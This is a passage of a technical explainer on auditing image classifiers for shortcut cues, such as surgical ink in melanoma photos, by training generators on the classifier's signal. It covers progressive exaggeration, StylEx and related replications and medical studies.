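# Training image generators on a classifier's signal to reveal its decision cues

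## What does it mean to train a generator on a classifier's signal?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each label it has learned, such as "melanoma" or "benign." Its developers train it on labeled examples without specifying which properties of the pictures to use, so they often do not know which ones it uses. Training an image generator on the classifier's signal is one way to find out. The generator is a second network that produces pictures, and researchers use the classifier's outputs to train it. They want a change in one of the generator's settings to change both something visible in the picture and the classifier's answer, so that a person can look at the result and name what changed. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version of this approach. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx,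 a method from Google that looks for many separate settings. In *DISSECT* (2021), Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues trained a generator to keep several such properties separate.

A dermatology study shows why someone might want to reveal a classifier's decision cues. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. It used photographs of 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink from a surgical skin marker. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the moles as harmless in the clean photographs but only 45.8% when ink was in the frame, so it labelled about 40 more moles as melanoma. Cropping the ink out raised the figure to 97.2%.

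The suspected cause is that ink appeared mostly in the melanoma images of the training data. That would make sense if doctors tend to outline the lesions that worry them. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, another melanoma study, raises the same risk about its own photographs.

A cue is any property of an image that changes the classifier's output, whether or not it is a legitimate reason for the decision. A jagged border is a cue that a dermatologist would accept. Surgical ink is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but that nobody meant the classifier to use. The researchers confirmed this shortcut by photographing each lesion twice, which they knew to do because they already suspected the ink. They would have needed another method to find a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

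### Heatmaps and counterfactual images

A cue's effect can be measured by how much it changes the classifier's output. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, which can take any value. A fixed formula then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. With two classes and a single logit z, the formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A cue that adds 2 to the logit therefore raises the probability from 50% to 88% if the logit starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. This is a good reason to measure effects in logits, as StylEx does.

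The most common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, which colors each part of a picture by how strongly it affects the output. In the melanoma test, the heatmaps did point to the blue markings, so heatmaps can work for a shortcut that sits in one place and looks like nothing else in the picture. But they only show where the important region is. As Lang and Mosseri (2022) note in *Introducing StylEx*, a highlighted region leaves open whether its color or its shape made the difference. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the mole is too dark, too large or too irregular. Singla and colleagues also point out that some diseases alter large parts of an image, which makes the heatmap light up nearly everywhere.

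Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue to a user who does not know about it. They planted artificial cues in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tried three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also indicate that a model relied on a cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some of these explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, the user of a heatmap has to guess which property of the highlighted region matters.

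A counterfactual image removes some of the guessing about which cues a classifier uses. It is a picture edited to show what would have to change for the classifier to answer differently. For example, it might show the same mole on the same skin but with a darker center, which raises the classifier's melanoma score. The edit shows which feature affects the score, but that feature may not be a reliable sign of the disease. Lang and Mosseri write that their method "explains a classifier, not reality."

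Not every picture with a different classification is useful here. A photograph of another patient's melanoma differs from the first picture in so many ways that it can't show which difference matters to the classifier. In an adversarial example, an attacker flips the label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes adversarial examples, which can lie well outside the set of realistic images, from explanations, which should stay inside that set as they cross the decision boundary. Editing pixels one by one doesn't ensure that the image stays realistic, so researchers turned to generators.

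### How the generators work

Most of these methods build on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs two networks. The generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated images and scores how real each one looks. The generator learns to produce images that score higher, while the discriminator learns to better tell real images from generated ones. After training, a small change to the latent code usually makes a small change in the image, which makes editing possible.

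Two additions to a plain GAN, an encoder and a conditioning input, help explain classifiers. A plain GAN only generates new images, but a doctor wants to know about a particular patient's photograph. An encoder turns a real image into a latent code, from which the generator can rebuild the image and then edit it. A conditional GAN takes an extra input besides the latent code, such as the label of the image it should produce. If that input is the classifier's output, or a target value for it, the result is a classifier-conditioned generator.

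StyleGAN2, the GAN design behind StylEx, first converts the latent code into an intermediate code of 512 numbers. From these it computes a larger set of style values, one for each channel of each layer, which control how strongly each channel contributes to the picture. The set of all style values, described in *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020), is called StyleSpace, and each value is a style coordinate. A generator for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style coordinates, of which 3,040 affect only color.

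Many of the other coordinates control a single visible attribute. In a generator of faces, Wu and colleagues found separate coordinates for whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. They also measured the extent to which each number in a code captures at most one attribute, on a scale up to 1. StyleSpace scored 0.75, the intermediate code 0.54 and the original latent code 0.31.

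### Searching a generator that never saw the classifier

The older method keeps a trained generator fixed and searches its latent codes for changes that change the classifier's output. In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) did this with BigGAN, a generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable a picture is. They learned a single direction θ in the latent space, so that moving a code from z to z + αθ should raise the memorability score by α. They trained θ by minimizing the squared difference between the target and actual scores over 400,000 random codes.

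People who played a memory game recognized the higher-scoring versions more often, but the direction changed many things at once. As the score rose, subjects tended to become larger, more centered, rounder, brighter and redder, with less clutter around them. With a melanoma classifier in place of MemNet, one such direction might darken the mole, widen it and add ink all at the same time, and a viewer could easily overlook the ink. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) later looked for several directions for the same scorer, and its memorability scores rose more steeply, with a slope of 0.90 against 0.52 for GANalyze.

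Wu and colleagues searched StyleSpace for coordinates that control properties they could name, such as gray hair. They collected images of gray-haired people and computed how far each style value lay, on average, from its usual level. They divided this by how much the deviation varied within the collection and inspected the coordinates with the highest ratios. Ten to 30 examples were usually enough. They found at least one controlling coordinate for 16 of 26 facial attributes, but none for the other ten, which included "young" and "chubby".

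Someone has to supply the examples for an audit, and nobody can supply them for a shortcut they don't suspect. One could feed in images that the classifier calls melanoma. The StylEx researchers tried the equivalent as a baseline, but it flipped few decisions. A coordinate may well differ between two groups of images without affecting the classifier.

Joshi and colleagues had already used the classifier to guide the search. They started from the code of a given photograph and adjusted it step by step until the label switched, following the gradient of the classifier's error, which measures how the error would respond to a slight change in each number of the code. They tested this on a hair-color classifier whose training data contained only black-haired men and blond women. A separate gender classifier detected a change of gender in 43% of the edited faces, compared with 17% when the hair-color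 classifier had been trained on mixed data. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) refined the method by restricting the gradient to directions in a fixed StyleGAN2 that have a known meaning, such as the outline of the face.

Searching a fixed generator can expose a shortcut only if the generator can produce it. That is a safe assumption for gender in a generator of faces, but not for a small sign of disease. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the objects in generated scenes with those in the training photographs and found that generators of church scenes left out people, cars and fences entirely, rather than rendering them blurred or distorted. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats this finding. A church scene without people still looks like a photograph, and ordinary GAN training has no term for the cues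 a particular classifier relies on.

The same problem arose in the StylEx work on retinal images. When the generator was trained without the classifier, it produced only eyes that the classifier classified as healthy. Searching such a generator cannot reveal the signs of disease that the classifier relies on. A generator trained this way could also leave out surgical ink if few of the training photographs contain it.

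### Where the classifier enters

The newer methods can bring the classifier into the generator's training in two ways. The generator can take the classifier's output as an input, which makes it classifier-conditioned and gives it a setting tied to that output from the start. Because networks can learn to ignore an input, all three methods also use a classifier loss. During training, they pass each generated image through the classifier and penalize the generator for the difference between the classifier's output and the intended one. The classifier stays fixed, while gradients passed back through it update the generator. The generator therefore has to produce the details the classifier responds to, even if leaving them out would not change the discriminator's output.

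After training, researchers can also use the classifier to rank the coordinates by their effect on its output. They change one coordinate at a time, run the edited images through the classifier and measure how much the output changes. Of the three roles, only this one leaves the generator unchanged, so it would also work on a fixed generator.

| Method | Classifier's signal as an input | Classifier loss | Ranking after training |
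|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive exaggeration (Singla and colleagues) | Target probability, as one of a series of steps | Compares the target with the output on the edited image | None, because there is only one path |
| StylEx (*Explaining in Style*) | Classifier's output on the original image | Compares the outputs on the original and the rebuilt image | Yes, over all style coordinates |
| DISSECT (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | Target probability, together with the number of a concept | Compares the target with the output on the edited image | Optional, by an importance score for each concept |

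In DISSECT, the user chooses the number of "concepts" in advance. For each one, the generator produces a concept traversal, a series of images in which the concept grows stronger and the classifier's output rises with it. These concepts are not coordinates of StyleSpace.

These methods need only limited access to the classifier. Singla and colleagues use its output and the gradient of that output with respect to the input image, but nothing from the intermediate layers. Ranking needs only outputs. Outside auditors would still need the vendor's cooperation to get gradients from a commercial product that returns only a diagnosis.

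A dermatologist will not review all 9,088 of the generator's style coordinates, so the rule that selects the top ten matters. If all ten darken the mole, they show only one cue, and another cue, such as ink, may rank eleventh and be missed. Distinctness is the degree to which viewers can tell the changes apart. If the ten are all different but changing them together doesn't alter the diagnosis, the classifier must also depend on something else. StylEx tests for this by measuring sufficiency, the share of images whose classification flips when only a few top-ranked coordinates change.

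## How does progressive exaggeration move an image across the decision boundary?

Progressive exaggeration edits an image in steps, each of which raises or lowers the classifier's probability by a fixed amount. Singla and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, with classifiers for "smiling" and "young", and on chest X-rays, with a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Given an X-ray that the classifier labels healthy, for example, the method can return a series of versions with rising probabilities of disease. The label switches when the probability crosses the decision boundary, normally 0.5. Features that visibly change across the series are candidates for the cues the classifier uses.

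### From a requested change to a new image

The method trains an explainer function, I(x, δ), which takes an image x and the change in probability δ that the user wants. If f(x) is the classifier's probability for the original image, the edited image x_δ should satisfy

f(x_δ) ≈ f(x) + δ.

Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.23 and the user requests a change of +0.5. The edited X-ray should then score about 0.73.

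Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and give the generator the number of the bin that contains the target, not the exact target of 0.73. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who reused this scheme in DISSECT, explain that conditional GANs usually have more trouble with continuous inputs than with discrete ones. A step of 0.1 makes ten bins, numbered from 1, so the original probability of 0.23 lies in bin 3 and the target of 0.73 in bin 8. If c(x, δ) is the bin that contains f(x) + δ, then c(x, 0) = 3 and c(x, 0.5) = 8. Targets of 0.71 and 0.78 share a bin, so they produce the same image.

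The generator G builds the new image from the encoder's latent code, E(x), and the bin number:

x_δ = I(x, δ) = G(E(x), c(x, δ)).

Running the same code through the generator with bins 1 to 10 gives the whole series. After training, a new X-ray needs only these passes through the networks, whereas xGEMs has to search for a new code for every image.

### A discriminator that knows the order of the bins

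Besides realism, the discriminator here scores how well an image fits its bin. Singla and colleagues adapted an existing design, the projection discriminator. One network, φ, reduces the image to a list of features, and another, ψ, turns the features into a score for realism. The standard design also learns a vector v_k for each bin k and adds its dot product with the features:

D(x, k) = ψ(φ(x)) + v_k · φ(x).

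This would suit unrelated categories such as cats and trucks. Probability bins have an order, however, and bin 8 should have more in common with bin 7 than with bin 1. Singla and colleagues therefore replaced the last term with an ordinal-regression term, a sum over all the lower bins:

D(x, k) = ψ(φ(x)) + Σ_{i<k} v_i · φ(x).

Each vector v_i now corresponds to whether the image belongs above bin i. An image presented as bin 8 gets the terms v_1 to v_7, and an image presented as bin 3 gets only v_1 and v_2. Neighboring bins differ by one term, which favors gradual changes along the series.

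During training, the discriminator receives each real image with the bin of its actual classifier output, so it can learn what high-scoring X-rays tend to look like, including features that the classifier doesn't use. If X-rays of sick patients are often darker, training can push the generator to darken its edits even if darkness doesn't affect the classifier.

### Three requirements and their losses

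Singla and colleagues set three requirements for an edited image. It should look realistic, the classifier should assign it the requested probability, and reversing the edit should restore the original. They enforce each requirement with its own training penalty.

For realism, they use the hinge version of the GAN loss. Averaged over many images, the discriminator minimizes

max(0, 1 − D(x, c(x, 0))) + max(0, 1 + D(x_δ, c(x, δ))),

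while the encoder and generator minimize −D(x_δ, c(x, δ)). In the example, the discriminator scores the real X-ray as a member of bin 3 and the edited one as a member of bin 8. If the scores are 0.4 and −0.2, the discriminator's loss is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. It would fall to zero if the real image scored at least 1 and the edited one at most −1. The generator's loss is 0.2, and it falls as the edited image's score rises.

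For agreement with the classifier, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the requested probability f(x) + δ and q for the actual output f(x_δ), the two-class formula is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is 0.73. If the edit has no effect and the classifier still outputs 0.23, the classifier loss is 0.56. The loss drops to 0.04 at an output of 0.60 and reaches zero at 0.73. The ordinal term in the discriminator also pushes the edited image toward the right bin, but only the divergence in the classifier loss compares the requested probability with the classifier's actual output.

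The return to the original takes two losses, both of which add up the absolute differences between pixels:

L_rec = ‖x − G(E(x), c(x, 0))‖₁

L_cyc = ‖x − G(E(x_δ), c(x, 0))‖₁.

In the first case, the request is for no change, so the generator rebuilds the X-ray from the X-ray's own code with bin 3, and the loss compares the result with the original. In the second case, the encoder processes the edited X-ray, which should score 0.73, and the generator takes it back to bin 3. If the edit removed a detail such as a wire, the generator may be unable to restore it, and the loss increases.

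The full objective is a weighted sum of these terms. Singla and colleagues gave the GAN and classifier losses a weight of 1 and the two reconstruction losses a weight of 100. They then varied the weights for the "young" classifier and used a face-recognition network to check whether the edited face still belonged to the same person. With the standard weights, 72.2% of the edits passed. None passed when the reconstruction losses were removed. Removing only the classifier loss raised the pass rate to 99.4%, perhaps because the generator could then leave the face almost unchanged. The pass rate did not fall steadily as the classifier loss was given more weight, since multiplying its standard weight by ten gave 96.8% and multiplying it by 100 gave 42.2%.

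The classifier's output on the edited images followed the requested probability almost perfectly for "young" and less closely for "smiling" and cardiomegaly. The images were also more realistic than those from xGEMs, whose generator tends to produce blurry ones. On a standard measure of the distance between real and generated images, where lower is better, progressive exaggeration scored 35.8 on smiling faces and 58.1 on X-rays, compared with 106.3 and 326.3 for xGEMs.

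Keeping the patient recognizable was harder. Singla and colleagues used the encoder's latent codes to check whether each original image was closer to its own edit than to the edits of other images. This held for 88% of the smiling edits but only 27.9% of the X-rays. The X-ray edits kept the size and shape of the lungs but often changed the collarbones and the anatomy of the breast.

### Does the heart grow?

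Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is a convenient test because doctors already know what should change. The generator receives no explicit information about heart size. If the classifier relies on heart size, the heart should grow in the generated images as the requested probability rises.

To measure this, Singla and colleagues trained a separate network to outline the heart in chest X-rays. They aligned each original with its edited version and used the alignment to adjust the outline. Average heart size increased with the requested probability. They also edited real X-rays that scored below 0.1 to score above 0.9, and did the reverse with X-rays that scored above 0.9. In both directions, heart size differed between the originals and their edits, with p-values far below 0.001.

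Singla and colleagues also compared the edited hearts with real hearts at the same end of the scale. The p-value was above 0.01 for healthy hearts and below 0.01 for enlarged hearts. They concluded that they could not confidently reject the hypothesis that the averages were equal. That conclusion is reasonable for the healthy hearts, but a p-value below 0.01 is usually evidence of a difference. The edits changed heart size in the right direction, but the edited enlarged hearts may not have matched real ones.

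The result is consistent with the classifier using heart size but doesn't prove that it does. Real X-rays with high scores tend to show larger hearts, so the discriminator alone could have trained the generator to enlarge them. A test with a planted shortcut and a comparison classifier provides better evidence.

### A planted gender bias

For that test, Singla and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognize smiles, one on data confounded by gender, in which every smiling face was male, and the other on data balanced by gender. They then trained an explainer for each classifier and ran both explainers on the same faces. A third classifier classified each edited face as male or female.

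| Classifier | Requested edit | Looks male | Looks female | Apparent gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Smiling | 52% | 48% | 12% |
| Confounded | Not smiling | 18% | 82% | 35% |
| Unconfounded | Smiling | 48% | 52% | 7% |
| Unconfounded | Not smiling | 47% | 53% | 8% |

With the unconfounded classifier, which had no planted shortcut, 7% to 8% of the edits still changed the apparent gender, because of side effects of the editing or errors by the gender classifier. With the confounded classifier, 35% of the "not smiling" edits did so, more than four times this background rate, which is good evidence that the method can expose a shortcut. The difference was much smaller for "smiling" edits, at 12% with the confounded classifier and 7% with the unconfounded one.

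The share of men and women among the edited faces gives a rough estimate of how many changed gender. If about 47% of the original faces were male, as the unconfounded classifier's edits suggest, the "not smiling" edits turned about 32 of every 100 faces from male to female, or two-thirds of the men, and 3 from female to male. The "smiling" edits would have turned only about 8 from female to male and 4 from male to female.

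Singla and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry, and nobody tested the two possible explanations given here. The first is that every smiling face in the training data was male, so a female face was always "not smiling". If the "not smiling" images also included men, which the description of the data does not specify, a male face could have either label. Making a face look female could then be enough to get a "not smiling" answer, while making it look male might not be enough to get "smiling". The second is that adding a smile may have raised the probability so much that little else had to change.

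An auditor therefore needs to make edits in both directions. Singla and colleagues describe the confounded classifier's edits as changing gender while adding a smile, but the measured effect was much larger when the smile was removed. An auditor who looked only at added smiles would find 12% and, without a clean classifier for comparison, could not know that 7% was normal.

People did not easily notice the shortcut. Singla and colleagues showed edits to crowd workers and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. "Smile and gender" was the winning answer 12.5% of the time for the confounded classifier and never for the unconfounded one. The changes were subtle and spread over much of the face. The question also mentioned gender, a hint that a real auditor would not have.

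Participants did better when asked which of four attributes was changing, correctly identifying the smile in 99% of cases, the beard in 87%, age in 72% and bangs in 50%. The series therefore makes an obvious change easy to recognize, but that is less useful for shortcuts, which an auditor may not be looking for.

### Keeping pacemakers in the picture

*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to address its trouble with fine detail on X-rays. It added a new reconstruction loss to preserve anatomy and support devices such as pacemakers. A doctor who sees a pacemaker disappear may think that the edited X-ray belongs to another patient. The journal version (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) also tested the edits on radiologists in training.

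The new loss compares an X-ray x with its reconstruction x′ by using two extra networks. One, S, marks regions such as the heart and lungs. The other, O, finds devices and gives a probability that one is present at each location. The loss is

L_rec(x, x′) = Σ_j [Σ S_j(x) |x − x′| / Σ S_j(x)] + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x′)),

where the inner sums run over pixels and j runs over the regions. Dividing by the size of each region gives a small region as much weight as a large one. The second part grows if the detector finds a pacemaker in the original but not in the reconstruction.

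Singla and colleagues apply this loss only when the generator rebuilds the original image, either directly or by reversing an edit. In the 2021 version, they explain that applying it to the edited image could bias the explanation toward the devices and regions in the loss. For example, if a classifier used pacemakers as a sign of heart disease, an explainer that had to keep every pacemaker could never reveal that shortcut.

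Many devices still disappear with the new loss. According to the detector, 52% of pacemakers remained after editing with this loss, compared with 40% under the plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. The detector was only about 80% accurate, so these are rough estimates. A missing pacemaker could mean that the classifier uses pacemakers or that the generator failed to draw one. In a further experiment, Singla and colleagues found that pacemakers had minimal importance for the classifier, which suggests that the generator failed to draw them.

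They trained separate explainers for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid in the lungs). The edits changed the classifier's diagnosis as requested in 91%, 97% and 98% of cases. CycleGAN, which translates between healthy and diseased X-rays without using the classifier, produced more realistic pictures, but only 43% to 57% of them changed the classifier's diagnosis.

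The edits also matched clinical signs. For cardiomegaly, Singla and colleagues measured the width of the heart relative to the chest, a ratio doctors consider abnormal above 0.5. For pleural effusion, they used a detector to score whether the recess at the bottom of the lung looked healthy, since fluid blunts its sharp angle. Both measures moved in the expected direction when the diagnosis changed, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less.

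### What the radiology residents understood

In the clinical study, Singla and colleagues showed six X-rays to 12 radiology residents. The residents first assessed each X-ray for cardiomegaly. They then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation and, in random order, with each of three explanations: a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a progressive exaggeration video. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 72 ratings for each type of explanation.

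The residents' average agreement that they understood how the system had reached its assessment was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.24 with CycleGAN, 3.31 with the heatmap and 3.72 with progressive exaggeration. Only progressive exaggeration scored significantly higher than no explanation. It did not score significantly higher than the heatmap, so the study does not establish that it helps doctors understand the system better than the heatmap does. The residents chose progressive exaggeration most often as the most helpful explanation. They also agreed more strongly that its changes related to cardiomegaly, with an average of 3.46 against 2.83 for CycleGAN, but they rated CycleGAN's images higher for realism and for looking like the same patient.

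These ratings measure whether residents felt they understood the classifier, not whether they were right. Even when shown no explanation, residents justified their understanding in 23 responses by saying that the decision was correct or by assuming that the system measured the heart as a radiologist would. A more direct test would have been to plant a shortcut and ask the residents to find it, but the study did not do this.

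Some of the written comments point to possible shortcuts. In 17 responses to the progressive exaggeration videos, residents mentioned changes in density, brightness settings or other properties unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate these with the disease, but say this needs more analysis. However, residents made similar comments in 17 responses to the CycleGAN videos, and CycleGAN never uses the classifier. The brightness changes could therefore come from differences between the X-rays of healthy and sick patients that the classifier ignores.

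### A single path

Even if the classifier responds to brightness, the video can't show how much of the effect comes from brightness and how much from the size of the heart. The explainer function has only one control, the requested probability. It returns one image for a given X-ray and bin, so the cues that the generator uses can't be varied separately.

Many different combinations of changes to an image can satisfy the classifier loss. Going from a probability of 0.23 to 0.73 means raising the logit by about 2.2. With a melanoma classifier, the generator might get the whole increase by darkening the mole. Or it might darken the mole less, for an increase of 1.2, and add surgical ink for the other 1.0. Both edits produce the requested probability, so the classifier loss is zero either way. The other losses and the training images determine which edit the generator learns.

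If the explainer learns only to darken the mole, the audit misses the ink. If it learns to change both cues together, the viewer may overlook the ink, as with a GANalyze direction. Requesting a larger change does not separate the two cues. Training an explainer for each diagnosis, as in the chest X-ray work, gives each diagnosis its own path, but each path still mixes the cues.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues raise this objection to most earlier methods of this kind, which assume that only one path crosses the decision boundary. They also use the example of surgical markings. Isolating the ink would require a second control that adds or removes it without changing the mole.

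## How does StylEx put a classifier's cues into the coordinates of a StyleGAN?

StylEx offers thousands of separate controls, one for each style coordinate of a StyleGAN2 generator. Ideally, one of them would add the ink and another would darken the mole. Wu and colleagues found that many coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 already control a single attribute. StylEx therefore keeps that design but changes the training to make the coordinates also cover what a particular classifier responds to.

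*Explaining in Style* applies the method to seven classifiers, all of which use the MobileNet network design and score at least 95% on their test images. Two classify animal faces, one as cat or dog and the other by species of wild cat. Two classify human faces, one by perceived gender and the other by perceived age. The other three distinguish healthy leaves from sick ones, 200 bird species, and retinal photographs with and without diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina.

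### From a photograph to style coordinates

An ordinary StyleGAN2 converts random numbers into an intermediate code, w. StylEx instead uses an encoder, E, to compute w = E(x) from a photograph x. It also runs the classifier on x and appends the output, C(x), to w. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the method with details from one of its developers and appended the logits. Since w has 512 numbers, the two logits from a two-class classifier bring the total to 514.

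Each style coordinate is a weighted sum of these 514 numbers plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine map:

s_j = a_j · w + u_j · C(x) + b_j.

Training determines the weights a_j and u_j and the constant b_j for each coordinate j. The generator builds a new image, x′ = G[E(x), C(x)], from all the coordinates. This image should look like the original and get the same output from the classifier.

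During training, StylEx learns only to copy images, whereas progressive exaggeration learns to edit them. Editing in StylEx starts only after training, when a search called AttFind ranks the coordinates by their effect on the classifier. The training loss has no term for the effect of changing a single coordinate.

### The four losses

The training loss is a sum of four terms:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

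The adversarial loss, L_adv, keeps the images realistic. In the logistic form that StyleGAN2 uses, the discriminator D minimizes

ln(1 + e^(−D(x))) + ln(1 + e^(D(x′))),

while the generator minimizes ln(1 + e^(−D(x′))). A rebuilt image with a discriminator score of −2 costs the generator 2.13, and one with a score of 2 costs it only 0.13.

The path regularization, L_reg, also comes from StyleGAN2. It encourages steps of equal size in w to change the image by roughly equal amounts:

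L_reg = E[(‖J_wᵀ y‖₂ − a)²].

Here E[·] is an average, not the encoder. J_w contains the derivatives of the image with respect to w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the length ‖J_wᵀ y‖₂. Without this term, a small step might leave the image unchanged in one part of the latent space and transform it in another. The term applies to w as a whole and does not separate the style coordinates from one another.

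The reconstruction loss makes the new image resemble the original in three ways:

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁.

The first part adds up the differences between pixels. The second, LPIPS, compares features that a separate trained network extracts from the two images, which matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The third runs the rebuilt image through the encoder and compares the resulting code with the original image's code. *Explaining in Style* gives no weights for these parts, but van de Geijn and colleagues list a weight of 1 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others.

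The last term is the classifier loss. Like progressive exaggeration, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it compares the classifier's probabilities for the rebuilt image with those for the original:

L_cls = KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)].

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a leaf a probability of 0.9 for "sick" and the rebuilt leaf only 0.6. The penalty is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats,

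where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the rebuilt leaf scored 0.1, because the generator had left out the signs of disease, the penalty would be 1.76.

### What the classifier loss and the conditioning contribute

The classifier loss matters most for small details. One sign of diabetic macular edema is the hard exudate, a small deposit in the retina. If an exudate covers 60 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, leaving it out changes fewer than 0.1% of the pixels, so the pixel loss hardly rises. But if the classifier relies on the exudate, the classifier loss rises sharply.

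This loss does not ensure that the generated image will include such details, although Lang and Mosseri write that it "guarantees" this. The loss compares only the classifier's outputs, and different cues can produce the same output. If a mole scores 0.9 for melanoma because of the ink beside it, the generator could omit the ink and darken the mole until the score returned to 0.9. The reconstruction loss discourages this, but only weakly if the ink mark is small.

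Conditioning, the use of C(x) as an input, connects every style coordinate directly to the classifier's output. StylEx uses it to help StyleSpace contain more attributes that affect the decision. However, the encoder processes the whole photograph, so w may already contain the same information, and training could then leave the weights u_j near zero. Conditioning could also make it easier for the generator to replace the ink with a darker mole, since C(x) supplies the score the new image has to reach.

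Neither addition ensures that each coordinate holds one cue. Suppose a generator has two coordinates, s₁ and s₂, and the images vary in the darkness of the mole, d, and the amount of ink, k. In a well-separated generator, d = s₁ and k = s₂, while in a mixed one, d = s₁ + s₂ and k = s₁ − s₂. Both can draw a dark mole without ink, for example d = 2 and k = 0, the first with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0 and the second with s₁ = s₂ = 1. The pictures are identical, so the discriminator, the classifier and the pixel comparison give the same results for both. The difference appears only when someone raises s₁ alone, which darkens the mole in both generators but also adds ink in the second.

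StylEx therefore depends on StyleGAN2's tendency to separate attributes on its own. Wu and colleagues measured that tendency in generators trained without a classifier, and *Explaining in Style* does not repeat the measurement on its own generators. It does compare StylEx with a version that lacks classifier-specific training, but that version omits both the conditioning and the classifier loss. The results favor including the classifier but don't show how much each part contributes.

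### Rebuilding the training

Google did not release the training code, which depended on internal software, so other researchers had to reconstruct it. Van de Geijn and colleagues learned that the original training took 250,000 steps, or about a week on eight graphics processors, and that the developers had tried two training schemes. One used only encoded photographs, and the other alternated between encoded photographs and random codes, applying only the adversarial loss to the random codes. Van de Geijn and colleagues did not know which scheme had produced the published results.

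Van de Geijn and colleagues tried both on small images of handwritten eights and nines. Only the first converged, and its training was unstable, with the reconstruction loss sometimes staying high for the whole run. The original StylEx may not have this problem, since the team used a different adversarial loss, the Wasserstein loss. In one run that converged, the classifier labeled every image an eight, so the generator had effectively trained without a classifier. Good reconstructions are therefore not evidence that the classifier's cues have entered StyleSpace. The team ran out of time to test whether classifier-based training changes StyleSpace at all.

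Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in a second replication also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained generators on three datasets at reduced resolution. Image quality fell as they changed more attributes in the same picture, plausibly because the generators were trained on copies alone and an image with many altered coordinates is unlike anything they produced in training.

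### Changes in the medical versions

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, adapted StylEx to retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. Their main change to the training addresses the problem of the missing ink. They match the classifier's internal activations, the values computed by its intermediate layers, as well as its output. Ink and a dark mole can lead to the same score, but they would probably produce different activations, so training would now penalize swapping one for the other. This requires access to the classifier's internals, which progressive exaggeration does not need. Lang and colleagues describe the matching only in words. Their formula for the classifier loss contains just the output term, so it does not specify which layers to match.

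The formula also reverses the order of the divergence, to KL[C(x) ‖ C(x′)]. For the leaf whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the penalty becomes 0.23 instead of 0.31. The difference is larger when one of the scores is close to 0 or 1. If an original scores 0.99 and its copy 0.5, the 2021 order gives a penalty of 1.61 and the later one 0.64. If the original scores 0.5 and the copy 0.99, the two penalties swap. The 2021 order therefore penalizes the generator more for losing the signs behind a confident diagnosis, while the later order penalizes it more for adding signs to an ambiguous image. Lang and colleagues do not discuss the change. They gave the reconstruction and classifier losses a weight of 0.1 each and trained for 500,000 steps on 512 by 512 pixel images, which took eight days on four Google TPU chips.

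*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) presents another version, which explains classifiers for three conditions on chest X-rays: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. It uses the predicted class instead of the classifier's exact output, and gives that class to the discriminator as well as the generator. The discriminator can then give a realistic X-ray of a healthy chest a low score if the label is "cardiomegaly". This puts extra pressure on the generator to draw the disease but also, as in progressive exaggeration, features that the classifier ignores. The predicted class is also coarse, because X-rays with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label.

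Atad and colleagues successfully trained on both random codes and encoded X-rays in every step, although a similar mixture had failed for van de Geijn and colleagues. The instructions for Atad and colleagues' code advise balancing the classes, so an auditor studying a rare disease would have to select the training images accordingly.

### Could one coordinate control the whole class?

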